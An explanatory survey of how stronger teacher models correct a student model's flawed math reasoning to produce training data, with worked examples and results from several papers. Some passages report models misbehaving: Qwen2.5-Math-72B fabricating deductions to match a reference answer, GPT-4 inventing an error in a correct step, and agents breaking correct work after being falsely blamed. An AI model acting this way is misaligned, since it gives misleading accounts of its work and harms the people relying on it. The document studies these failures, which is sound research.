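# Teacher-model correction traces: having a stronger model locate, explain and rewrite errors in a language model's reasoning

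## What a correction trace is, with one worked example

A language model writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. When it solves a mathematics problem, it usually writes out its reasoning in steps before stating an answer, so one wrong step tends to make later steps wrong too. One way to train a weaker model to avoid such mistakes is to have a stronger model find, explain and correct the errors in its wrong solutions, then train the weaker model on the corrected text. The stronger model is the *teacher*, the weaker one is the *student*, and the teacher's output for one wrong solution is a *correction trace*.

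In a correction trace, a teacher model locates an error, explains its cause and rewrites the faulty part so that the solution can continue. An, Ma and colleagues (2023) asked their teacher model for exactly these three things in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, whose method is usually called LeMa. The phrase "correction trace" appears in *SuperCorrect* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), although other papers also use it for a model's revisions of its own work.

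### The marble problem

One of the LeMa examples concerns a girl who keeps marbles in jars. The first jar holds 80 marbles, the second holds twice as many, and the third holds a quarter as many as the first. How many marbles does she have? The student's solution runs as follows:

1. The first jar holds 80 marbles and the second holds 2 × 80 = 160.
2. The third jar holds 80 / 4 = 20.
3. She has 160 + 20 = 180 marbles in total.
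4. The answer is 180.

The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4, returned a correction in three fields:

- **Incorrect step:** step 3.
- **Explanation:** the sum covers only the second and third jars, and the first jar belongs in the total too.
- **Correct solution:** from step 3 onward, 80 + 160 + 20 = 260, so the answer is 260.

A *reasoning step* is one self-contained move in a solution. In practice it is often just the text between two line breaks, which causes trouble because some models break lines after every phrase and others hardly at all. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked where the reasoning first goes wrong. Before the experts began, a language model redid the line breaks.

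The *first error* is the earliest step that is wrong given the problem and the steps before it. In this example, it is step 3, even though its arithmetic is correct (160 + 20 = 180). Zheng and colleagues count a step as wrong if it has a mathematical or logical error, misunderstands a concept or misses a condition. The forgotten jar is probably closest to a missed condition.

Zheng and colleagues ask for only the earliest error because it is the one point on which annotators can hope to agree. Step 4 of the marble solution copies its number correctly from step 3, but the number is wrong, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether step 4 is an error. Zheng and colleagues give the similar case of a solution that finds x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does valid algebra with the 2.

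The steps before the first error, here steps 1 and 2, are the *valid prefix*. A good correction keeps them. The LeMa reviewers graded a sample of corrections on three levels, and the top grade, which the marble correction received, required the new steps to continue from those the student had already written. Later formats make the prefix explicit. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) have the teacher write a short diagnosis, copy the valid prefix word for word, and continue to the answer. An and colleagues replace the prefix with an ellipsis because, they argue, copying old steps teaches the student little.

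### How it differs from other training signals

A correction trace is one of several things a researcher could train on after a student gets a problem wrong. For the marble problem the alternatives would look roughly like this:

| Signal | Content for the marble problem | Location of the error | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction trace | Step 3 omits the first jar; 80 + 160 + 20 = 260 | Yes | Yes | Yes, starting from the student's own steps |
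| Fresh teacher solution | 80 × (1 + 2 + ¼) = 260 | No | No | A complete solution, perhaps by another route |
| Label per step | Right, right, wrong | Yes | No | No |
| Critique without a rewrite | Step 3 omits the first jar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Student's own revision | A second attempt, which may give 260 or 180 again | Only if the student finds it | Only if the student finds it | Only if the second attempt is right |

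The standard alternative, which a correction trace has to beat, is a fresh solution. An and colleagues built their baseline by having GPT-4 solve the training problems again and discarding the solutions with wrong answers. A fresh solution gives the student a path that works, but doesn't show that this student can already work out the contents of each jar and goes wrong only when it adds them up.

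For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people mark each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were misleading or unhelpful but not strictly wrong. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues point out that checking the final answer already shows that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and that labeling the steps up to the first wrong one also shows exactly where it is. They used the labels to train a separate model that scores solutions, so the model that wrote the solutions did not learn directly from the labels.

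A critique also gives the reason. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o critique answers of doubtful quality to 50,000 questions, then trained student models to write those critiques. About 56% of the answers were judged correct, so many of the critiques find no fault. One student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 57.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.4% for the same model trained on GPT-4o's new solutions to the same questions. The comparison is fair in most respects, though the team chose its best checkpoint by accuracy on 500 problems from MATH, which is also one of the six benchmarks. The result is decent evidence that critiques can teach a model something that solutions do not. Critiques and correction traces overlap, since a critique may also suggest an improvement.

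A student can also revise its own work without a teacher. In an example from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It multiplies out to 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. After a general prompt that there might be an error, which doesn't say where, it replaces the 8 with 1 (the remainder when 8 is divided by 7), gets 24, and arrives at the right answer, 3. Such a revision uses wording the student can certainly produce, which may not be true of a teacher's text, but it adds no knowledge the student lacked. Yang and colleagues have the teacher and student both correct the same faulty step, show only the teacher the known correct solution, and train the student towards the teacher's version.

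### How a student learns from a correction

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the simplest method. The researcher adjusts the student so that a target text becomes a more probable continuation of an input. In LeMa, the input is the problem with the wrong solution, and the target is the correction. Only the target counts towards the adjustment, so the student isn't trained to write the wrong solution.

*Preference training* uses pairs of texts for the same input, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common version in this line of work, does this without first training a separate model to score the texts.

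Both methods can run on stored data, which may contain other models' mistakes rather than the student's. An and colleagues, for example, collected wrong solutions from several models, including GPT-4, and trained other models on the corrections. Even when the mistakes are the student's own, the student changes during training and may stop making them. *On-policy training* avoids this by having the student write a new attempt before each small update and applying the training signal to that attempt. The teacher need not be a larger model. In on-policy self-distillation, it is a frozen copy of the student that can also see a worked solution. At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token, without writing a correction, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*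 (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) audits this method in detail.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a separate choice that limits how much of the student can change. A model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA freezes these tables, trains two much thinner tables beside each one, and adds their product to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has almost 17 million entries, while the two thin tables together have about half a million at the setting An and colleagues used. They used a variant, QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights to save memory. Researchers with modest hardware often train this way because the savings are large.

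Most of the results come from three sets of problems. GSM8K has 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems, all grade-school word problems like the one about the marbles. MATH has 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions, in five levels of difficulty. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder contest, and its 2024 set has only 30 questions, so one question changes a one-attempt score by more than three percentage points.

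### Better first answers or better self-correction

A student model trained on corrections might improve in two ways. It might make fewer mistakes, so that its first answer to the marble problem is 260. Or it might still write 180, then check its work, notice the missing jar and change the answer. Many experiments measure only the first kind of improvement, although the word "correction" suggests the second. For LeMa, An and colleagues asked only for ordinary solutions at test time, so the modest gains they report are in first answers.

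A model's final score can rise without the model getting better at correcting itself. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer MATH problems twice. Before any training, it scored 52.6% on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second, because it corrected 4.6% of the problems but changed 15.8% from right to wrong. They then fine-tuned it on stored pairs of wrong and right solutions, along with some pairs in which both were right. Afterwards it scored 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Someone who saw only the final score rise by 13.6 points might credit self-correction, but the model had learned to give slightly better first answers and then leave them alone. No teacher wrote these pairs, so the result does not settle what a teacher's corrections would do, but a rise in the final score could be misread in the same way there.

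In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in models that keep checking their work after reaching an answer. They trained two small student models on solutions that contained either one candidate answer or as many as six, keeping the total amount of training text equal. The six-answer version raised accuracy by about 4 points on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and the later checking added 0.3.

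### Why corrections might help, and why they might not

The case for correction traces is that they focus training on the steps where the student fails. The marble student doesn't need more practice doubling 80. Zhu and colleagues argue that the first few steps after the error are the main difficulty, because a student that gets through them is working from a sound position and can usually continue correctly. Yang and colleagues add that in preference training, if the worse text in a pair is a whole wrong solution, training makes its correct early steps less likely along with the faulty one. Starting the pair at the first error avoids this.

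The student may learn what a correction looks like without learning how to make one. The LeMa format makes this more likely because its prompt states that the original solution is incorrect. A student can therefore do well on such data without judging whether anything is wrong, which is the first thing it would have to do when reviewing its own work. Zhu and colleagues are similarly concerned that a teacher's reasoning may be so far beyond the student's ability that training on it yields only "superficial pattern matching".

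Some evidence supports the worry. Qiu and Agarwal trained students of 4 and 8 billion parameters on verified corrections, and the students learned to predict them. But when the students had to continue from a solution that already contained an error, none of the training variants improved their rate of recovery. This was a pilot with one family of models, so the evidence is limited.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It studies a "blind spot" in which models often miss errors in their own output that they would fix in someone else's. Fine-tuning on examples of errors and their corrections shrank this blind spot by 76%. The improvement appeared on mathematical tests, even though more than 98% of the sampled examples had nothing to do with mathematics. The student seems to have learned a general habit of stopping to reconsider, not just the form of a correction,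 though it would still need enough mathematical ability to find the right fix.

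## Choosing the wrong solutions to be corrected

Researchers get wrong solutions for the teacher to correct from the student they plan to train, from a pool of several models, or by deliberately putting mistakes into correct solutions. They also have to decide what counts as a wrong solution and how hard the problems should be.

### The student's own errors or a pool

The student's own errors are the natural choice because they show what it gets wrong. Yang and colleagues took 20,000 wrong results from three student models they had already fine-tuned. However, a fairly good student makes few errors on its training problems, and many of those errors may be alike.

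An and colleagues pooled errors from LLaMA-2, WizardLM, WizardMath, Text-Davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They got 12,523 usable corrections on GSM8K and 6,306 on MATH, and could train several different students on the same set. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LEMMA*, object that a pool includes errors the student would never make. This is plausible, since GPT-4 probably fails mostly on problems that a small student can't begin to solve, but nobody has tested it in isolation. Pan and colleagues re-ran An and colleagues' method, LeMa, and got lower scores than with their own, but the two methods also differ in how they correct the errors.

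Another way to get more varied errors is to raise the student's *temperature*, which makes it choose less probable tokens more often. Pan and colleagues found that this made LLaMA3-8B produce nonsense it would not normally write. One of their examples starts as a calculation about selling duck eggs and ends up discussing glazed muffins and cashiers. Correcting such text would teach the student very little, so they kept the temperature at a moderate 0.7 and planted errors to add variety.

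### Planting errors in correct solutions

Pan and colleagues combined the student's own errors with planted ones, as follows:

1. GPT-4o sorted the errors in several models' solutions by type. Misread questions, misapplied formulas and calculation errors were the most common.
2. The student, LLaMA3-8B, attempted the GSM8K and MATH training problems, and the team kept its wrong solutions.
3. For each problem, the team drew an error type at random, with common types more likely. GPT-4o then played a careless student. Given the reference solution, it wrote a new one with a plausible error of that type and carried on to a wrong answer.
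4. The team cut each wrong solution off just after its first error.
5. GPT-4o corrected each error in two ways, once by repairing the step and continuing, and once by starting the problem again.

After the team discarded corrections with wrong final answers, 88,900 examples remained.

Starting again helps when the student's method is valid but clumsy. In one problem, x + y = √3 and x² + y² = 5, and the student must find x³ + y³. The student solves a quadratic equation for x and gets the root wrong. Even with the right root, it would have to cube awkward expressions. Squaring the first equation is much easier, because it shows that xy = −1, so the answer is √3 × (5 + 1) = 6√3.

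Pan and colleagues then removed parts of this design one at a time. The full version scored 38.3% on MATH. The score was 32.1% with only the student's own errors and about the same number of examples, and 34.1% without the fresh starts. Leaving the wrong solutions at full length lowered the score most, to 22.8%. They attribute the benefit of planted errors to variety. Planted errors may also help by covering more problems, because a student's own errors come only from problems it got wrong, while GPT-4o can plant an error in a solution to any problem.

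A student model can plant errors in its own correct solutions, without a separate teacher. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the student changed about ten tokens in a step by replacing, swapping or deleting something, such as a number or a term in a sum. The original step serves as the correction, so the two steps form a pair for preference training. Training on these pairs alone raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's MATH score from 52.2% to about 58%. Ordinary pairs of whole right and wrong solutions did equally well, and training on both kinds together raised the score to 59.9%.

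The method suits small slips, which Xu and colleagues say make up about 75% of Qwen2-7B's errors. It did not help Qwen2-72B on AIME, where the model solved 4 of 30 problems before and after. They suggest that its failures there were not slips. The 75% figure also seems inconsistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that misread questions are the most common error on MATH. Both teams used GPT-4o to classify the errors. They studied different models, but some of the disagreement probably comes from how each team defined its categories. This matters if those categories are used to choose which errors to plant.

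The strongest evidence against planted errors comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models trained only on recognizing and correcting the errors, not on writing them.

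Wu and colleagues tried to make the planted multiplication errors realistic. They collected 100 solutions with real errors from each model and sampled 10,000 planted errors at the point where each real error occurred. At least 95% of the real errors appeared word for word among the planted ones. Even so, the models mostly learned to recognize planted errors. On sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of planted errors but only 8% of real ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones. Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of real multiplication errors, but it corrected only 40% of them and sometimes repeated the mistake.

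These results don't necessarily contradict Pan and colleagues, who mixed planted errors with real ones and mainly measured whether the student solved new problems. Wu and colleagues used only planted errors, generated by fixed rules, and their tasks and models were very small. Still, for teaching a student to correct itself, a mix that includes the student's own errors seems safer than planted errors alone.

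### Selecting by the final answer

Most of these methods count a solution as wrong if its final answer differs from the known correct answer. A program can check this almost instantly, so researchers can sort hundreds of thousands of solutions without reading them.

The weakness is that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In an example from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model sets up a completely wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and in the next step states without justification that x = 73, which is correct. In the competition problems of *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), logical fallacies and guessing account for most of the errors in solutions with flawed reasoning.

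Estimates of how often this happens vary with the task and with what counts as an error:

- *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports very low marks for the reasoning in 66 of 996 mathematics solutions with right answers, or 6.6%.
- In *EngTrace* (2025), an automatic check of engineering solutions found arithmetic slips in between 0.6% and 14.3% of the leading models' correct answers. Models that show more arithmetic have more chances to slip.
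- Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

In the physics study, 107 solutions contained an error, but selecting by final answer would have missed 24 of them (22%) because their final answers were correct. The exact share is uncertain because the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of those 24. Missing such solutions is probably tolerable for correction data, at least when the student makes plenty of errors that do change the answer.

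Including errors hidden in solutions with the right answer would also make corrections harder to check. Researchers usually keep a correction only if it ends in the known answer, and a solution that already had that answer would pass the test however bad the correction was. Hidden errors can also get into datasets made by deliberately adding errors to solutions. Xu and colleagues assumed that the steps in a right-answer solution were correct before they added errors to them, so some of their "correct" steps were presumably wrong already.

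The opposite mistake is to count a good solution as wrong because the answer key is wrong. The teacher is then asked to find an error in a sound solution. Yeadon and colleagues checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. Answer keys for school-level problems are probably much more reliable, but the risk grows as researchers move to harder problems.

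### How hard the problems should be

An and colleagues wanted more corrections than the MATH training problems could supply, so they had GPT-4 write new problems based on existing ones, called *seeds*. The usual practice was to choose seeds at random, but they saw drawbacks to seeds that were very easy or very hard. Models can already solve new versions of an easy problem, so they make few mistakes to correct. New versions of a very hard problem produce plenty of mistakes, but the teacher's corrections are likely to be wrong too.

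They therefore chose seeds only from problems in their correction data. At least one model had got each of these problems wrong, and GPT-4 had corrected the wrong solution to reach the known answer. Problems that appeared more often in the data were more likely to become seeds. GPT-4 produced three answers to each new problem, and the team used the majority answer as the reference answer. If all three differed, they dropped the problem.

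This selection beat random seeding on MATH when both used 10,000 seeds. Adding the new problems raised LLaMA-2-70B's score from 25.0% to 29.3%, but most of that rise could come from having more data, so the comparison with random seeding is better evidence for choosing problems of medium difficulty. The answer keys are a weak point because GPT-4 scored only 42.5% on MATH, and two matching answers out of three can easily both be wrong.

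The benefit of adding problems also depended on how An and colleagues trained the student. Full fine-tuning gained much more from the extra problems than QLoRA did, although the two had performed about equally on the original data. A researcher limited to QLoRA may therefore gain little from expanding the problem set.

Pan and colleagues later got better results by making more corrections for harder problems. In a variant called LEMMA-Hard, they set the number of corrections for each problem at 20 times the student's failure rate, so a problem the student fails a quarter of the time gets five and one it always fails gets 20. With about the same amount of data as before, the MATH score rose from 38.3% to 44.8%. This still fits the reasoning behind LeMa's seeds, because harder problems are useful only if the teacher can correct them, and GPT-4o is a stronger teacher than the original GPT-4.

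Without a stronger teacher, hard problems are less useful. Xu and colleagues needed at least one right and one wrong solution from the student for each problem. Sampling more solutions let them include more problems, but accuracy fell. Their explanation is that the student nearly always got the added problems right or nearly always got them wrong. A lone right answer after many failures may also be a lucky guess, and so a poor example to learn from.

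### Sorting problems by how the student fails

A failure rate doesn't show whether the student keeps making the same mistake or a different one each time. Zhu and colleagues use this distinction to decide what kind of correction to request. The student attempts each problem five times, and they calculate two numbers:

- **Error rate:** the number of wrong answers divided by the number of attempts.
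- **Consistency:** the number of times the most common wrong answer appears, divided by the number of wrong answers.

Problems with no wrong answers are excluded. A failure is *sporadic* if the error rate is below 0.6. At 0.6 or above, it is *stubborn* if the consistency is at least 0.8 and *inconsistent* if it is lower. With five attempts, a failure is stubborn if three or four answers are wrong and all the wrong answers are the same, or if all five are wrong and at least four are the same.

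Suppose that a student attempts the marble problem eight times. The right answer is 260. Here are three patterns it might produce:

| Answers | Error rate | Consistency | Failure | Correction to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 six times, 240, 260 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 6/7 = 0.86 | Stubborn | Several different ways of avoiding the same mistake |
| 180, 180, 280, 280, 240, 100, 560, 260 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 2/7 = 0.29 | Inconsistent | A complete, structured solution |
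| 260 six times, 180, 280 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 1/2 = 0.50 | Sporadic | A repair of the faulty step only |

In the first pattern, the student nearly always leaves out the first jar. The researcher would give the teacher one of the solutions that end in 180. Adding 80 to the total would correct that solution but might not stop the student from repeating the mistake. The teacher should also explain why the mistake is easy to make and offer another method or a check, such as counting the jars before adding them up.

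In the second pattern, the student makes a different mistake almost every time. It leaves out a jar, takes a quarter of the wrong jar (giving 280), or reads "a quarter" as "four times" (giving 560). Correcting one of these mistakes would leave the others, so the student needs a dependable procedure: listing the jars, working out each amount, then adding all three. In the third pattern, the student already has a dependable procedure and only needs to be shown where it made an error.

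The method compares only final answers, so two different mistakes that lead to the same number look like one stubborn error. A wrong answer key would also look like a stubborn error, because a student that reliably solves the problem would give the same correct answer every time and be marked wrong.

Zhu and colleagues applied this to 395,000 problems derived from GSM8K and MATH. In the first pass, the student, Llama-3.1-8B, got about 63,000 of them wrong at least once. For each of these, the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote five corrections using the prompt for that kind of failure. The team discarded corrections with wrong answers and kept the one whose first eight sentences after the error were most probable for the student.

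Trained on 88,900 examples, the Llama student averaged 79.7% across five sets of problems, compared with 77.3% for the same model trained on LEMMA's data. A second student, DeepSeek-Math-7B, averaged 80.6%, compared with 78.8%. Both students scored lower on MATH than their LEMMA-trained versions, by 2.6 and 1.8 points, so the advantage comes from the easier word problems.

Two further comparisons help to explain the gains. The team trained students on fresh teacher solutions to the same problems, and on corrections chosen at random from those with right answers:

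| Training data, one example per problem | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh teacher solution | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Random correct correction | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| Correction most probable for the student | 79.0% | 80.0% |

Corrections chosen at random beat fresh solutions by less than a point. For Llama, most of the improvement came from picking a correction the student could plausibly have written itself.

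Zhu and colleagues nevertheless credit most of the gain to sorting the failures. When they replaced the three prompts with a single one, Llama's average fell from 79.0% to 72.9%, three points worse than training on fresh solutions with no corrections. However, the single prompt was always an instruction to make the smallest possible repair, much like the prompt for sporadic failures. The drop is therefore good evidence against using minimal repairs on every problem. To find out whether the sorting itself helps, they would also need to try the structured prompt on every problem, or assign the three prompts at random.

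## Writing the prompt that locates, explains and rewrites the error

After selecting incorrect solutions, researchers have to ask the teacher for corrections in a form that a program can turn into training data. A general request for feedback would produce readable comments, but a program couldn't reliably split them into a location, a cause and a repair. Published prompts therefore specify the output in detail. They also determine whether the teacher sees the correct answer and what it should do if it can't find a mistake.

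### Three published prompts

The LeMa prompt from 2023 is the simplest. An and colleagues tell GPT-4 that the solutions "may contain errors" and ask for the three fields seen in the marble correction: incorrect step, explanation and correct solution. Four worked examples follow. In one, James spends $2,000 to make a movie and sells 50,000 DVDs at a profit of $9 each, and the original solution gives his total profit as $450,000. The sample correction identifies step 4 as the error, explains that it ignores the $2,000, and rewrites the ending to reach $448,000. The prompt then gives the new problem and its wrong solution, without a reference solution. It ends with "Incorrect Step:", so GPT-4 has to begin by naming one.

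The SuperCorrect prompt from 2024 describes a format instead of giving examples. Yang and colleagues have the teacher put each of the student's steps inside its own numbered tag, a pair of labels that mark where text begins and ends. The teacher evaluates every step. If it finds an error, it adds a Cause tag and a Correction tag inside that step's tag, and it finishes with the right answer in an Answer tag. For the marble problem, steps 1 and 2 would come back unchanged, and the tag for step 3 would also contain the cause and the correction.

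This prompt has two versions. The teacher gets the *grounded* version, which tells it to judge the steps by the problem and a reference solution. The student gets the ungrounded version, which mentions only the problem but is otherwise worded the same. Yang and colleagues also use the ungrounded version to test whether the student can correct itself.

The third prompt dates from October 2026 and asks for the most. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, present a training method called RC-OPD, in which the teacher returns a JSON record, a set of named fields that a program can read. The teacher sees the problem, the student's solution, the reference solution and a note of which part it may change. Its record contains:

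- a status, which is "ready", "unresolved" or "route_break"
- the location of the error
- one repaired step
- the reason for the error, and the goal, meaning the intermediate result that the step should have reached
- a short derivation that leads from the facts in the problem to the repaired step by the student's own method

For the marble problem, the goal would be the total for all three jars, and the derivation would start with 80, then find 2 × 80 and 80 / 4, and end with the sum. The teacher stops there, and the student writes the rest of the solution. If the student makes another mistake, the teacher repairs a step in the new part.

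| | LeMa | SuperCorrect | RC-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Not shown | Shown to the teacher only | Shown to the teacher only |
| Numbering | Already in the solution | Added by the teacher | Written by the student |
| Error to find | "The incorrect step" | Any error in any step | The earliest substantive error |
| Cause | An explanation | A concise cause | A reason and a goal |
| Repair | Everything from the faulty step on | The faulty step and the final answer | The faulty step |
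| If the teacher finds no error | No instruction | No Cause tag | "Unresolved", with no repair |

### Numbered steps and the first error

If the steps in a solution are numbered, the teacher can give the error's location as a single number, and a program can cut the solution at exactly that point. If they aren't, the teacher has to quote the faulty text word for word, as Shen and colleagues ask it to do in such cases.

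Numbering the steps can go wrong whether the teacher or the student does it. A teacher that numbers the steps while correcting them, as in SuperCorrect, may also tidy up the student's wording, so it is worth comparing its version with the original. A student that numbers its own steps may not follow the format. For one analysis, Shen and colleagues collected 88 wrong solutions to competition problems and excluded 30, for reasons that included unusable stage formatting and unreliable diagnoses.

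The error's location seems to matter more to the researcher than to the student model. An and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-70B on corrections with one field removed at a time. Its scores fell clearly without the explanation or the corrected solution, but less without the location. An and colleagues suggest this is because the other two fields already show which step is wrong. A researcher still needs the location to separate the valid steps before the error from the rest.

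The prompt should ask for the first error, because "the incorrect step" is ambiguous when one mistake has made several steps wrong. If the teacher chose step 4 of the marble solution, the real error would stay in the supposedly valid prefix, and the student would learn to continue from it. SuperCorrect's prompt asks for errors in every step, but Yang and colleagues keep only the correction of the first faulty one. A prompt printed in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) asks for the step that derailed the reasoning rather than the step where the failure becomes visible, and tells the model to stop at the first step it can't justify.

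Better wording won't remove every disagreement about where the first error is. Yeadon and colleagues found that two neighboring steps were often both defensible as the first error in their physics solutions. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that models tend to place a misreading of the question much later than it occurs, presumably because it doesn't show until the student uses it in a calculation. Models tend to place a missing or superfluous quantity slightly too early.

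### Repairing one step or the whole remainder

In LeMa, the teacher rewrites everything from the faulty step to the end. This gives the researcher a final answer to check and a complete text to train on. But the teacher then writes much of the text, including steps the student could have managed alone.

A single repaired step stays closer to what the student wrote, but it usually has no final answer to check. Shen and colleagues tested such repairs by letting the student continue from the repaired step. They took 100 wrong solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and repaired up to three steps in each, one at a time. The student reached the right answer in 51 cases after one repair, 85 after two and 95 after three.

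Some of these recoveries probably come from another attempt rather than the repair, since the experiment has no control that retried without one. In a separate test on other problems, a larger model, Qwen3-4B, got 30% right when it continued from the valid prefix of a wrong solution with no repair. The figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the benefit of one repair is well below 51 points. The rise from 51 to 85 also shows that many students go wrong again after the first repair. A teacher that writes the whole rest of the solution would hide this second weakness.

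A correction of any length should continue the student's method. In one example from An and colleagues, a dog walker works four hours a day, five days a week. The student's first step multiplies these to get 20 hours a week. GPT-4 finds a real error in step 2, but its new step 2 goes back to a single day and counts minutes, so the result of step 1 is never used. The final answer is right, and the reviewers marked the correction down only for this break with step 1. A student trained on many such examples might learn to abandon correct early steps.

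When the student's method can't be repaired, the RC-OPD teacher returns "route_break" (the route is the student's method) and no repair. This prevents awkward corrections but discards the example. An alternative in these cases is a fresh start, which improved the student's score in Pan and colleagues' work. A researcher could ask for a local repair first and request a new solution only if the teacher judges the method unfixable.

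### Showing the teacher the reference solution

A reference solution saves the teacher from having to solve the problem, and it makes errors easier to find. Srivatsa and colleagues measured the second benefit. They gave six models wrong solutions and asked for the first wrong step under three conditions: with no reference, with the reference, and with a correct version of the student's own solution. The model wrote this version itself beforehand, using the reference but keeping the student's method. On competition problems, where guessing at random would score 9.5%, four of the models scored as follows:

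| Model | No reference | Reference | Student's solution, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

The comparison between conditions is still useful, although these models are old and a current teacher would probably score much higher. A reference solution often differs from the student's in method and number of steps, so the teacher can't find the error just by reading down the two until they differ. In one example, the student uses an unknown x over six steps, while the reference calculates the answer directly in three. Rewriting the student's solution first makes the two line up. This is another reason to ask for a repair that keeps the student's method, since it can help the teacher find the error as well as help the student use the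 correction.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math, the exception in the table, shows the main danger. It often left the student's first error uncorrected and made new false deductions later so that the answer would match the reference. In one case it gave several contradictory values for x. It could solve the same step correctly when working on the problem alone, so lack of ability doesn't explain the failure. Seeing the reference answer seems to have let it work toward the right answer without fixing the original error.

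Yeadon and colleagues found a milder version of this with much harder questions. When they supplied the answer, the checking models missed fewer faulty solutions (17% instead of 38%) and named the exact first error more often (38% instead of 26%). But they also placed the error too late more often (35% instead of 21%), probably because a model with the answer works backwards from the wrong ending and stops too soon.

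On balance, the prompt should include any available reference. Yang and colleagues credit the reference for much of the accuracy of their corrections, although they did not test their teacher without it. The prompt should also limit how the teacher uses the reference, because the teacher may copy a result from it without deriving it. Shen and colleagues tell the teacher to check correctness against the reference but follow the student's method. A researcher who has only final answers, like An and colleagues, can still discard corrections that reach a wrong answer.

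### The presupposition problem

A prompt that says a solution is wrong can lead the teacher to invent an error. LeMa's teacher prompt says only that the solution may be wrong, unlike the version its student trains on, which says outright that it is. But the sample corrections all fix an error, and the teacher must give an incorrect step in the first field, so the word "may" probably makes little difference.

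One poor correction reported by An and colleagues shows the result. Tom, Tim and Paul have 152 photos altogether. Tim has 100 fewer than the total, Paul has 10 more than Tim, and the question is how many Tom has. The student correctly calculates Tim's number, 152 − 100 = 52, but gives it as Tom's. GPT-4 objected to the subtraction, saying that Tim has 100 fewer than the total, "not the total amount of photos minus 100", although the two are the same. It still reached the right answer, 38, so a check of the final answer would not have caught the invented error.

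That solution did contain a mistake, one step later. The most direct evidence of how often models object to work with no mistakes comes from code review. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether programs met their written requirements. On average, the models rejected 42% of the supposedly correct programs when they only had to give a verdict, and 61% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. An earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), attributes this to a bias towards assuming that the code needs patching, which arises when a model has to justify its verdict and write a patch.

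The true effect is probably much smaller. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study with six newer models and found that many of the "correct" programs had real defects. On programs that passed stronger tests, false rejections rose from 10.6% for a verdict alone to 14.0% with an explanation and 16.0% with an explanation and a fix. After Farrag examined the disputed programs individually, the rise was only from 3.7% to 5.9%. Some unnecessary fixes did break working code, however. Excluding programs that turned out to be faulty, 35 of 121 fixes to correct programs (29%) failed the tests or did not run.

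These reviewers could always answer that a program was fine, so the experiments measure only the effect of asking for an explanation and a fix. A few others test what happens when the prompt claims that errors exist:

- In a proofreading example from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o found one error in a passage. Told to expect six, it reported exactly six, some of them complaints about spacing. In another example Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to expect five, reported only two.
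- Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, falsely blamed AI agents for problems with work that was correct. The worst of 14 models damaged the work in 60% of runs, and stronger models often did so after finding the evidence that supported it.
- In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a model looked again at 22 correct arithmetic steps after a suspicious message and kept all of them.

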